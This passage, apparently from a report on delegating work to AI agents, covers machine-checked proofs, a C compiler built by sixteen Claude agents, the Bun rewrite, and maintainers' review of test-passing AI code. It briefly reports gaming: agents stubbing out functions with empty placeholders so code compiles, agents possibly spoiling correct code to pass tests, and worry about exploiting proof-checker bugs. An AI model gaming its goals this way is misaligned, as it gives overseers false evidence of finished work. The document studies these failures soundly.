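where O means "up to a constant factor". The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c someone picks, the exponent eventually falls below cn, which contradicts the hypothesis.

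The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant, it is still one half when n has 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions), far more than any computer could store. The result therefore changes what computer scientists know about 3-SAT but doesn't help anyone solve a real instance faster.

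According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). Anthropic's researchers delegated the discovery, then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's explanation also took human effort. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) relays a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

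OpenAI's Lean proof certifies a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, with (log log n)² in the exponent in place of log log n. The fraction still shrinks to zero, but more slowly, so Lean certified that the hypothesis is false but not the exact speed that OpenAI announced. Szeider read the formal statement and reported the day after the announcement that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. He could do this without judging the proof itself, so a person checking such work may need to read only the formal statement.

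Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Both aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the argument. A month later, Cook reported another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

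### What a person still has to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't tell whether that statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless translation into Lean is

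```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement looks right but is false, because ℕ, Lean's set of natural numbers, includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it. Its negation, that there are natural numbers with a^n + b^n = c^n and n at least 3, has a one-line proof. An agent asked to prove or refute the careless version could therefore return a refutation that Lean accepts but that has no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

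A wrong definition is harder to spot because the theorem can still look correct. Suppose someone leaves out "2 *" in the definition of "odd" above, so that n is odd if n = k + 1 for some k. Every number except zero now counts as odd. The line that begins "theorem" hasn't changed, and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the theorem now means only that the square of a nonzero number is nonzero.

Nobody would miss that in a two-line file, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project post reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest ones carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is the existence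 of a proof. This makes sense for a classification, since defining one of the groups wrongly would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But a proof doesn't help rule out mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, such as the missing "2 *".

The 3-SAT proofs had a milder problem of this kind. Proving anything about running time in Lean requires defining what counts as a step. Both companies' Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Novaknown says that Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out on the day of the announcement that the link between the two models was informal, and that by 6 November he reported machine checks closing the gap for both companies' proofs. Anthropic had also used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its printed one. Copies of the same model may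 misread a definition in the same way, so a human reader adds more than another copy would. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it.

Sometimes the Lean code omits the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena Project found that in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, so a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main result would be responsible for the mistake.

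A person also has to check for missing steps and extra assumptions. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof and add their own axioms. Someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The command "#print axioms" reveals both by listing every unproved assumption a theorem depends on. Most ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms, so anything else on the list needs an explanation.

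Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the results of such checks on a small website's own 26 Lean files. Six different kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and the site audited itself, but the result fits the pattern in OpenAI's release, where the proofs were sound and the descriptions of them were sometimes wrong.

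The kernel is software, so it can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. He hasn't seen an agent do this without being told to. The usual protection is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner built a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mathematicians used it in November 2026 on an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

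Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The Xena Project post reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such hardware is expensive, but running the check takes far less human time than reading 13 million lines.

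### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. The November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows the difference between certifying a theorem and explaining it, because people had the certificate and an expert reading of the proof within days of each other.

The conjecture concerns how often a computer must look at its input. Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks than ordinary computers, usually because the input contains a hidden pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could also do this for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern. They showed that the answer is no if a claim about polynomials is true.

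If a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Roughly, the conjecture is that if the value of such a polynomial varies much from input to input, at least one bit has a substantial effect on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, then repeat with the most influential remaining bit. After a number of looks that grows only as a fixed power of T, the polynomial is nearly constant for most inputs, so the ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer "yes".

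PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system built on a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The proof is correct. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had already written their own exposition.

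Someone who only needed to know whether the conjecture was true could have relied on the certificate alone. The experts' reading made the proof's ideas available for other problems. They could see, for example, that it combines several lines of earlier work on Boolean functions and combinatorics. Understanding a proof also helps people avoid misinterpreting the theorem. Aaronson complains that a well-known computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones. The proof rules out one kind of speedup that Aaronson and Ambainis already expected not to exist, and it doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's method for factoring large numbers.

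A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls working through a difficult manuscript as a student in 1985 until he was satisfied with every line, but he couldn't explain the intuition behind it when his advisor asked. Machine checking makes this more common. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how the proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining the argument. That proof is correct too, but mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true have to work out the reasons from the code.

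### Why few tasks are like this

Proofs are easy to check because a short, exact statement can define success, and because nothing outside the file affects whether a proof is valid. Most work lacks one or both of these features. An agent could prove that its program follows the office manager's rule for merging donors, but not that the rule distinguishes a father from his son. In open-ended research, much of the work is deciding which question to ask, so there is no exact statement to prove at the start.

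Outside mathematics, proof checking is practical mainly for software, because a program is a precise object. In formal verification, a machine-checked proof shows that code meets a specification, an exact description of what the code must do. Galois's *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have verified cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems this way, but that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write. In Galois's early trial, Claude Code could finish many difficult steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

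Agents have since made such proofs much easier to produce. In an earlier 2026 talk, also titled *Lean*, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, got the new code to pass the library's test suite, and then proved it correct for every possible input. A test suite is a weaker check because it covers only the inputs somebody thought to include.

The specification can still be incomplete. An obvious requirement for compression software is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that copies the file unchanged meets this requirement without saving any space, so a person would have to notice that the specification doesn't cover size. For the discount-code box on the shop's checkout page, an agent could prove that no order uses two codes, but only if somebody had thought to require it, and it couldn't prove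 that customers will find the box.

A proof can also describe an idealised program instead of the one that runs. Differential privacy protects people in published statistics by adding chosen random noise. The mathematics is sound, but an attack broke this protection by exploiting the way computers round numbers, according to a talk on the website of Lean (2026). SampCert, a library for generating the noise, addresses this with a proof that the code itself is correct, which takes more than 12,000 lines of Lean. Most programs have no full specification, let alone a proof, so people who delegate the programming have to rely on tests.

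## A C compiler built by sixteen agents

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tested how far agents could get on a large program with almost no guidance except tests. He had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other system software. According to his *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote all of the code, about 100,000 lines of Rust. The resulting compiler could build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

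### Why a compiler suits delegation

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. The translation can be judged objectively, and Carlini had more ways to check it than most people who delegate work. The C standard defines what each part of the language means, and compiler developers have published large test suites. Many existing C programs also have their own tests, so if a newly compiled database starts giving wrong answers, the compiler is the likely cause. Anyone unsure how a C program should behave can also compile it with GCC, a free compiler from 1987, and run it.

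It also helps that compilers work in stages, which a team can build and test separately. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), an experienced compiler writer shows why this matters with a rough calculation. The new compiler has 351 source files. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.9^351, or about 1 in 10^16. A group of 11 files would all be correct 31% of the time, and 13 independent attempts at the group would almost certainly include a correct one. As with proofs, real attempts aren't independent, and agents usually repair faulty code instead of starting again. Either way, each part needs a test that can distinguish a correct version from an incorrect one.

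### How the agents worked

To keep the agents from stopping to wait for him, Carlini wrote a short script that started a new session with the same prompt whenever the last one ended. In the prompt, he told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents had to keep notes on the state of the project. They ran in isolated containers without internet access and didn't need permission for their actions.

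No agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. Carlini gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design.

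He also had to write test output for agents instead of people. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the details to a file. Each error went on one line with the word "ERROR" and the reason, so it was easy to search for. Agents also don't keep track of time well and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. An agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so sixteen agents each running a random 10% would cover about 81% of the tests between them.

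Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini set up a system that tested every change and blocked any that broke existing code. This helped the agents check their work, but he reports that fixes and new features still frequently broke existing ones as the project approached the limit of what the model could do.

Until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they could work on separate failing tests or on separate programs such as SQLite and Redis. The kernel was one huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

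Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If not, the agent moved some of the new compiler's files back to GCC and tried again. Suppose the new compiler handles 100 files and mistranslates one. An agent can find the bad file in at most seven builds by halving the list of candidates each time, since 2^7 is more than 100. Each agent had a different random set of files, so they could find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some files failed only in combination with another file, and finding those pairs took a separate search.

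### Where the human effort went

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. He collected test suites, wrote scripts to build other people's software, watched for the agents' mistakes, and designed new tests to catch them. He thinks the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise agents will solve the wrong problem.

This makes the experiment less hands-off than it first appears. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests and finding workarounds when the agents got stuck. Carlini delegated the code but kept revising the definition of success as the agents worked. In the earlier formula, b, the time spent on the brief, is therefore much larger than the time it takes to write a prompt. Carlini doesn't report his hours,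 and the $20,000 doesn't include them.

He could spread some of that effort over several attempts, because he used the same project to evaluate the whole Claude 4 series. He also started with test suites that other people had spent years writing. Someone who delegates a new kind of program has no such test suites to start from, and writing good enough tests could take longer than writing the program.

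### What the tests missed

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites and could build PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and the game Doom, but it was incomplete. An x86 computer starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode. The code the compiler produced for this stage took up over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler called GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's versions in his demonstration.

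Outsiders soon found more problems. Three days after Carlini's post, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reported that the new compiler handled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking them failed with about 40,784 errors. That test used the compiler's own assembler for those files, which probably explains why the result differed from Carlini's. Another user found that the "Hello world" example in the project's instructions didn't compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu because the compiler couldn't find two standard files.

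The compiled programs were also slow. A copy of SQLite built with the new compiler gave correct answers, but it took over two hours to run a benchmark that a copy built with GCC, with optimisations switched off, ran in 10.3 seconds, a 737-fold difference. One query accounts for nearly all of the difference, and without it the slowdown would be roughly tenfold. The benchmark's author blames inefficient use of the processor's registers, repeated about a billion times. This can't be the whole explanation, because if every repetition is 12 times slower, the total is only 12 times slower. The GCC version also finished that query in 0.047 seconds, too fast for a billion repetitions. The two copies probably searched the data in different ways. If so, the new compiler may have a bug that changes how SQLite searches but not the answers it gives.

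Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, found a smaller but still large penalty. On eight standard benchmarks, programs built with the new compiler performed more than 70% worse on average than those built with GCC, and one consistently crashed on an ARM processor. Shape of Code found that the compiler contains code for a common optimisation, calculating a repeated expression only once, but doesn't perform it. A test that checks only a program's output would pass with or without the optimisation.

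A C compiler must also reject certain invalid programs, but this one often accepts them. Shape of Code lists arithmetic on whole data structures and conflicting declarations of the same name. It suggests that the model saw few of these errors because it learned mostly from code that compiles. The tests may be a simpler explanation. According to Anthropic's GitHub page for the project, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, each end-to-end test compiles a program, runs it, and compares the output and exit code with the expected ones, so these tests don't check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs.

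The most serious faults were miscompilations, where the compiler reports no error but produces a program that behaves wrongly. In C, for example, negating the unsigned 32-bit number 8 gives 4,294,967,288. The new compiler could treat the result as −8, so a test for whether it was greater than zero would come out false instead of true.

John Regehr (2026), whose research group develops compiler-testing tools, looked for such faults with programs randomly generated by YARPGen and Csmith. YARPGen works out what each program should print. Csmith can't, so the tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares what the resulting programs print. Someone on GitHub had already reported that the new compiler, despite passing 99% of familiar tests, got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong.

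Regehr shortened each failing YARPGen program to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex so it could fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler handled about 200,000 new programs from each tool without an error. If one Csmith program in 67,000 still triggered a bug, a clean run of that length would happen only about 5% of the time. The result applies only to the kinds of programs these tools generate, and Regehr expects other bugs to remain. He discarded one of Codex's fixes because the shortened program contained code whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. He delegated the repairs successfully, but he needed expert knowledge to choose the tests and notice that one was invalid.

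### Lattner's review of the design

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the code and its history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) calls the project a milestone because the agents kept a coherent design across a whole system. He compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. It follows textbook designs closely, and he found nothing new in it.

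Lattner thinks several design choices helped the compiler pass tests but wouldn't work well for other programs. skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026) reproduces his examples. He calls the part that generates machine instructions a "toy", and says the optimiser rereads assembly text when it should use a structured representation of the program. He also says the parser recovers poorly from errors in the user's code. His main complaint is that the compiler appears not to read the system's header files, which describe the functions a program can use, and instead has the contents its tests need hard-coded, so he expects it to generalise poorly beyond its test suite.

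Regehr's results are more encouraging. He had thought the compiler might be so specialised for its tests that nobody could repair it, but 11 small fixes were enough for the programs he generated. Both findings may be right, because Regehr's bugs concerned arithmetic, number types and optimisation, not header files. Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near expert standard. Design faults like these rarely make a test fail, but they matter to anyone who has to maintain the program.

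### A longer project with closer supervision

Three months later, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 agents at a time to rewrite Bun, a program he created that many people already relied on. Bun runs JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

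The old program served as the reference, as GCC had for Carlini. Its test suite of about a million checks was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it also worked on the new version. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. The first full run went wrong within two minutes because agents were undoing one another's work. He stopped this by forbidding the commands responsible.

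A later mistake came from the wording of a goal. Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, and they replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. He then told the agents that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output himself and corrected the process instead of editing code by hand. He supervised the agents closely, making decisions that affected thousands of files at once.

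On 14 May the new version passed its tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that "barely anyone noticed". Everyday use is a better test than a benchmark, although rare faults can take a long time to appear.

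### Whether compilers are a special case

Carlini called the project "clean-room" because the agents had no internet access, but critics point out that Claude's training data included GCC and LLVM. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, and he notes that some observers found pieces closely resembling existing code. Shape of Code searched elsewhere for a selection of the new compiler's comments and found no matches, which is some evidence against word-for-word copying but not against translation.

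The objection is a good reason not to expect the same success on an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't fully explain the result. According to Carlini, earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and the one Opus 4.5 produced still couldn't compile any large real project. These models had presumably been trained on much of the same published code, so that training wasn't enough by itself.

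Later projects haven't separated the effect of good tests from the effect of familiar material. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution*, Cheng (2026) reports that agents built another C compiler in Rust in just over 120 hours, for $44 in model charges. It passed all of one test suite and most of two others, but a C compiler is still familiar material. The Rust version of Bun was a new program, but the agents could translate it from the original.

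*Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) moves further from this pattern. Agents made a first-person shooter without human help over several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. The system kept the tests agents used while coding separate from an independent evaluation, which was sensible given how differently Carlini's compiler did on familiar and new tests. Hu reports that the game is playable and its story is coherent. But a story can't be checked for quality against a reference like GCC, so someone still has to play the game to judge it.

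## Code that passed its tests, judged by project maintainers

Carlini had unusually thorough tests for his compiler, and outsiders still found faults in it within days. Most software has less thorough tests, but it also has maintainers, who decide what goes into a project and have to look after it later. METR asked some maintainers whether they would accept agents' work that had already passed its tests.

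### Pull requests and SWE-bench Verified

On GitHub, someone who wants to change a project usually opens a pull request, which shows the lines they propose to add or remove and explains why. Automatic checks run, maintainers comment, and the contributor revises the change until a maintainer merges it into the project or closes the request. In September 2026, more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

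SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 Python projects that people have already fixed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the original problem report and the code from before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests on the agent's work, which the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, as a sign that nothing else has broken. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

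### METR's study

METR (2026) recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

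The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects, and accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it, though they could sometimes have guessed. The projects' usual automatic checks didn't work on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them not to object if a change came without new tests, which made things easier for the agents.

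A maintainer may reject work that a colleague would accept. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they rated them 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with about 35 points without it. These gaps imply that on average about 58% of attempts passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing changes. By these averages, that share was about six in ten before the adjustment and slightly over four in ten after it.

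The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI work about as often as good human work. It also depends on only 47 human changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

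When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the benchmark's problems take people similar amounts of time. METR found weaker evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this mostly disappeared when it left out models that weren't the best available at their release.

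### Why maintainers turned down passing code

METR sorted the rejections by main reason: the change didn't fix the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to failures of core function, so the maintainers were objecting to more than style. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor but also drew more complaints about core function, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than Anthropic's models'.

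METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller, earlier study, gives examples of such faults. METR's own staff reviewed 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made to two large projects. None was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed all the human-written tests.

In one task, on a tool called Hypothesis, the agent's code failed at its core function. Hypothesis generates test data of a specified type, and the agent had to make it accept aliases, which are new names for existing types. The agent's version ignored rules registered for an alias. If a programmer defined "Percentage" as another name for whole numbers and registered a rule that it must lie between 0 and 100, the tool would still have generated any whole number. Two of the human-written tests caught this, and the faulty change would have passed without them.

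An agent can damage other code when it edits something that several parts of a program share. On the shop's checkout page, for instance, it might get discount codes to work by changing how the program rounds prices. The discount tests pass, but the monthly invoices use the same rounding and no longer match what customers paid.

METR's example of poor quality is a function that splits text into visible characters, counting an emoji as one. The agent's version did the same job as the human one and passed its tests, but it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and didn't use a counting function that the project already had. The whole change also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR's reviewer thought it would take 15 minutes to fix.

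### What better tests could catch

More tests would catch many failures of core function and much of the damage to other code, if somebody thinks of the right cases. A test that compares invoices with payments would expose the rounding mistake. Formatting tools also catch some quality problems. The maintainers in METR's study didn't have their projects' usual tools, so they may have noticed some faults that those tools would ordinarily have caught first.

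Other faults depend on what the maintainers expect to do with the code later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to send every warning in a program through one new function, LOG_WARNING. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's current output can't detect the fault. But if the maintainers later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

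Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to turn this kind of knowledge into checks. More than 20 maintainers wrote down what would make them refuse a change. Some of the checks are automatic, such as limits on which files an agent may touch. Another runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. A language model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainers' written criteria. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which is far too long for a single small change, though a project could reuse general rules for later work.

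### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem was to add type information to the diagrams that the tool pylint draws of a program. The tests required a new function called "get_annotation", the name the original programmer had used, but the problem report never mentioned that name. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that wasn't in the description. One description covered only a missing solution to a type of equation, but the human change had also fixed two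 other problems, and the tests checked all three.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had put the rate between 5% and 10%. In a small, non-random sample of 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem.

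Models can sometimes pass an unfair test because they have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

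Overly strict tests waste time when people delegate their own work. The earlier formula holds only if the check never rejects good work. If the check wrongly rejects a share f of good work, and the person then does the task by hand, the expected time rises by pfT. For the two-hour donor list, with an 80% success rate and one in ten correct results rejected, that adds nearly ten minutes. An agent that can see the failing test may also spoil correct code to make the test pass.

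### Revision after review

METR does not treat its result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions could also fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. A delegated change that a maintainer refuses may therefore just need another round of work.

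Repairing a refused change instead of redoing it by hand can make a large difference to the time saved. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing change mergeable. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do a task from scratch. Suppose that a brief takes 10 minutes, a review takes 15, and the reviewer accepts 40% of changes at the first attempt. If the reviewer redoes every refused change by hand, the expected time is 25 + 0.6 × 78, or about 72 minutes, only about 6 minutes less than without an agent. If the reviewer repairs the refused changes, the expected time is 25 + 0.6 × 26, or about 41 minutes.

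The 26 minutes is a rough estimate from only four changes, and it assumes that a person makes the repairs. Whoever makes them, the reviewer has to notice the fault first. If the agent makes them, the reviewer also has to write comments and review the result again. This is quick when the comment is "use the counting function we already have", but slow when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the comments then amount to a second brief. In that case, a checkpoint before the agent wrote any code would have taken less time.

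Studies of real projects suggest that these extra rounds are common but that the increase is modest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and warns against crediting merges to agents alone, since reviewers' feedback and edits contributed to some of them.

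### Merge rates since METR's study

The models in METR's study are now old. The Decoder reports a comment by Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, that even a two- to tenfold gap closes fast at the current rate of progress. FrontierCode has newer figures, but they are scores on a set of criteria, not merge rates, and a change that fails any essential criterion gets zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. So agents have improved considerably, but a maintainer would still have good reason to send back many of their first attempts.

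In real projects, agents' changes also fare worse than people's. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 agent-written and 1,130 human-written pull requests meant to improve software performance, collected up to June 2026. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the humans'. In both groups, about half of the pull requests that reported any validation included no performance measurements, so a reviewer would have had to trust that performance had improved or measure it.

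Code quality explains only part of such differences. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a project merged them. Projects also differ in how they treat agents. Among the performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33%, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some pull requests are refused for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises work by Ehsani and colleagues in which common reasons included duplicate requests and reviewers who stopped responding. But it also cites Watanabe and colleagues, who compared pull requests by the same people in the same projects and still found a lower merge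 rate for those made with Claude Code.

A merge doesn't prove that the work was good either. Many agent pull requests get no review, according to research by Duma and colleagues cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds that a merged change needed a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of human changes needed one, for example, about 15% of agents' changes would. These figures include only faults that were discovered. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, so people delegated much of the repair work too.

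## Thirty-six programmers and the defects no test showed

To measure how many defects people miss, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a planted defect that no test showed. The programmers repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they were usually confident that the code was right.

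### Six tasks and three kinds of code

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some noticed they were checking less only after an obvious mistake. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

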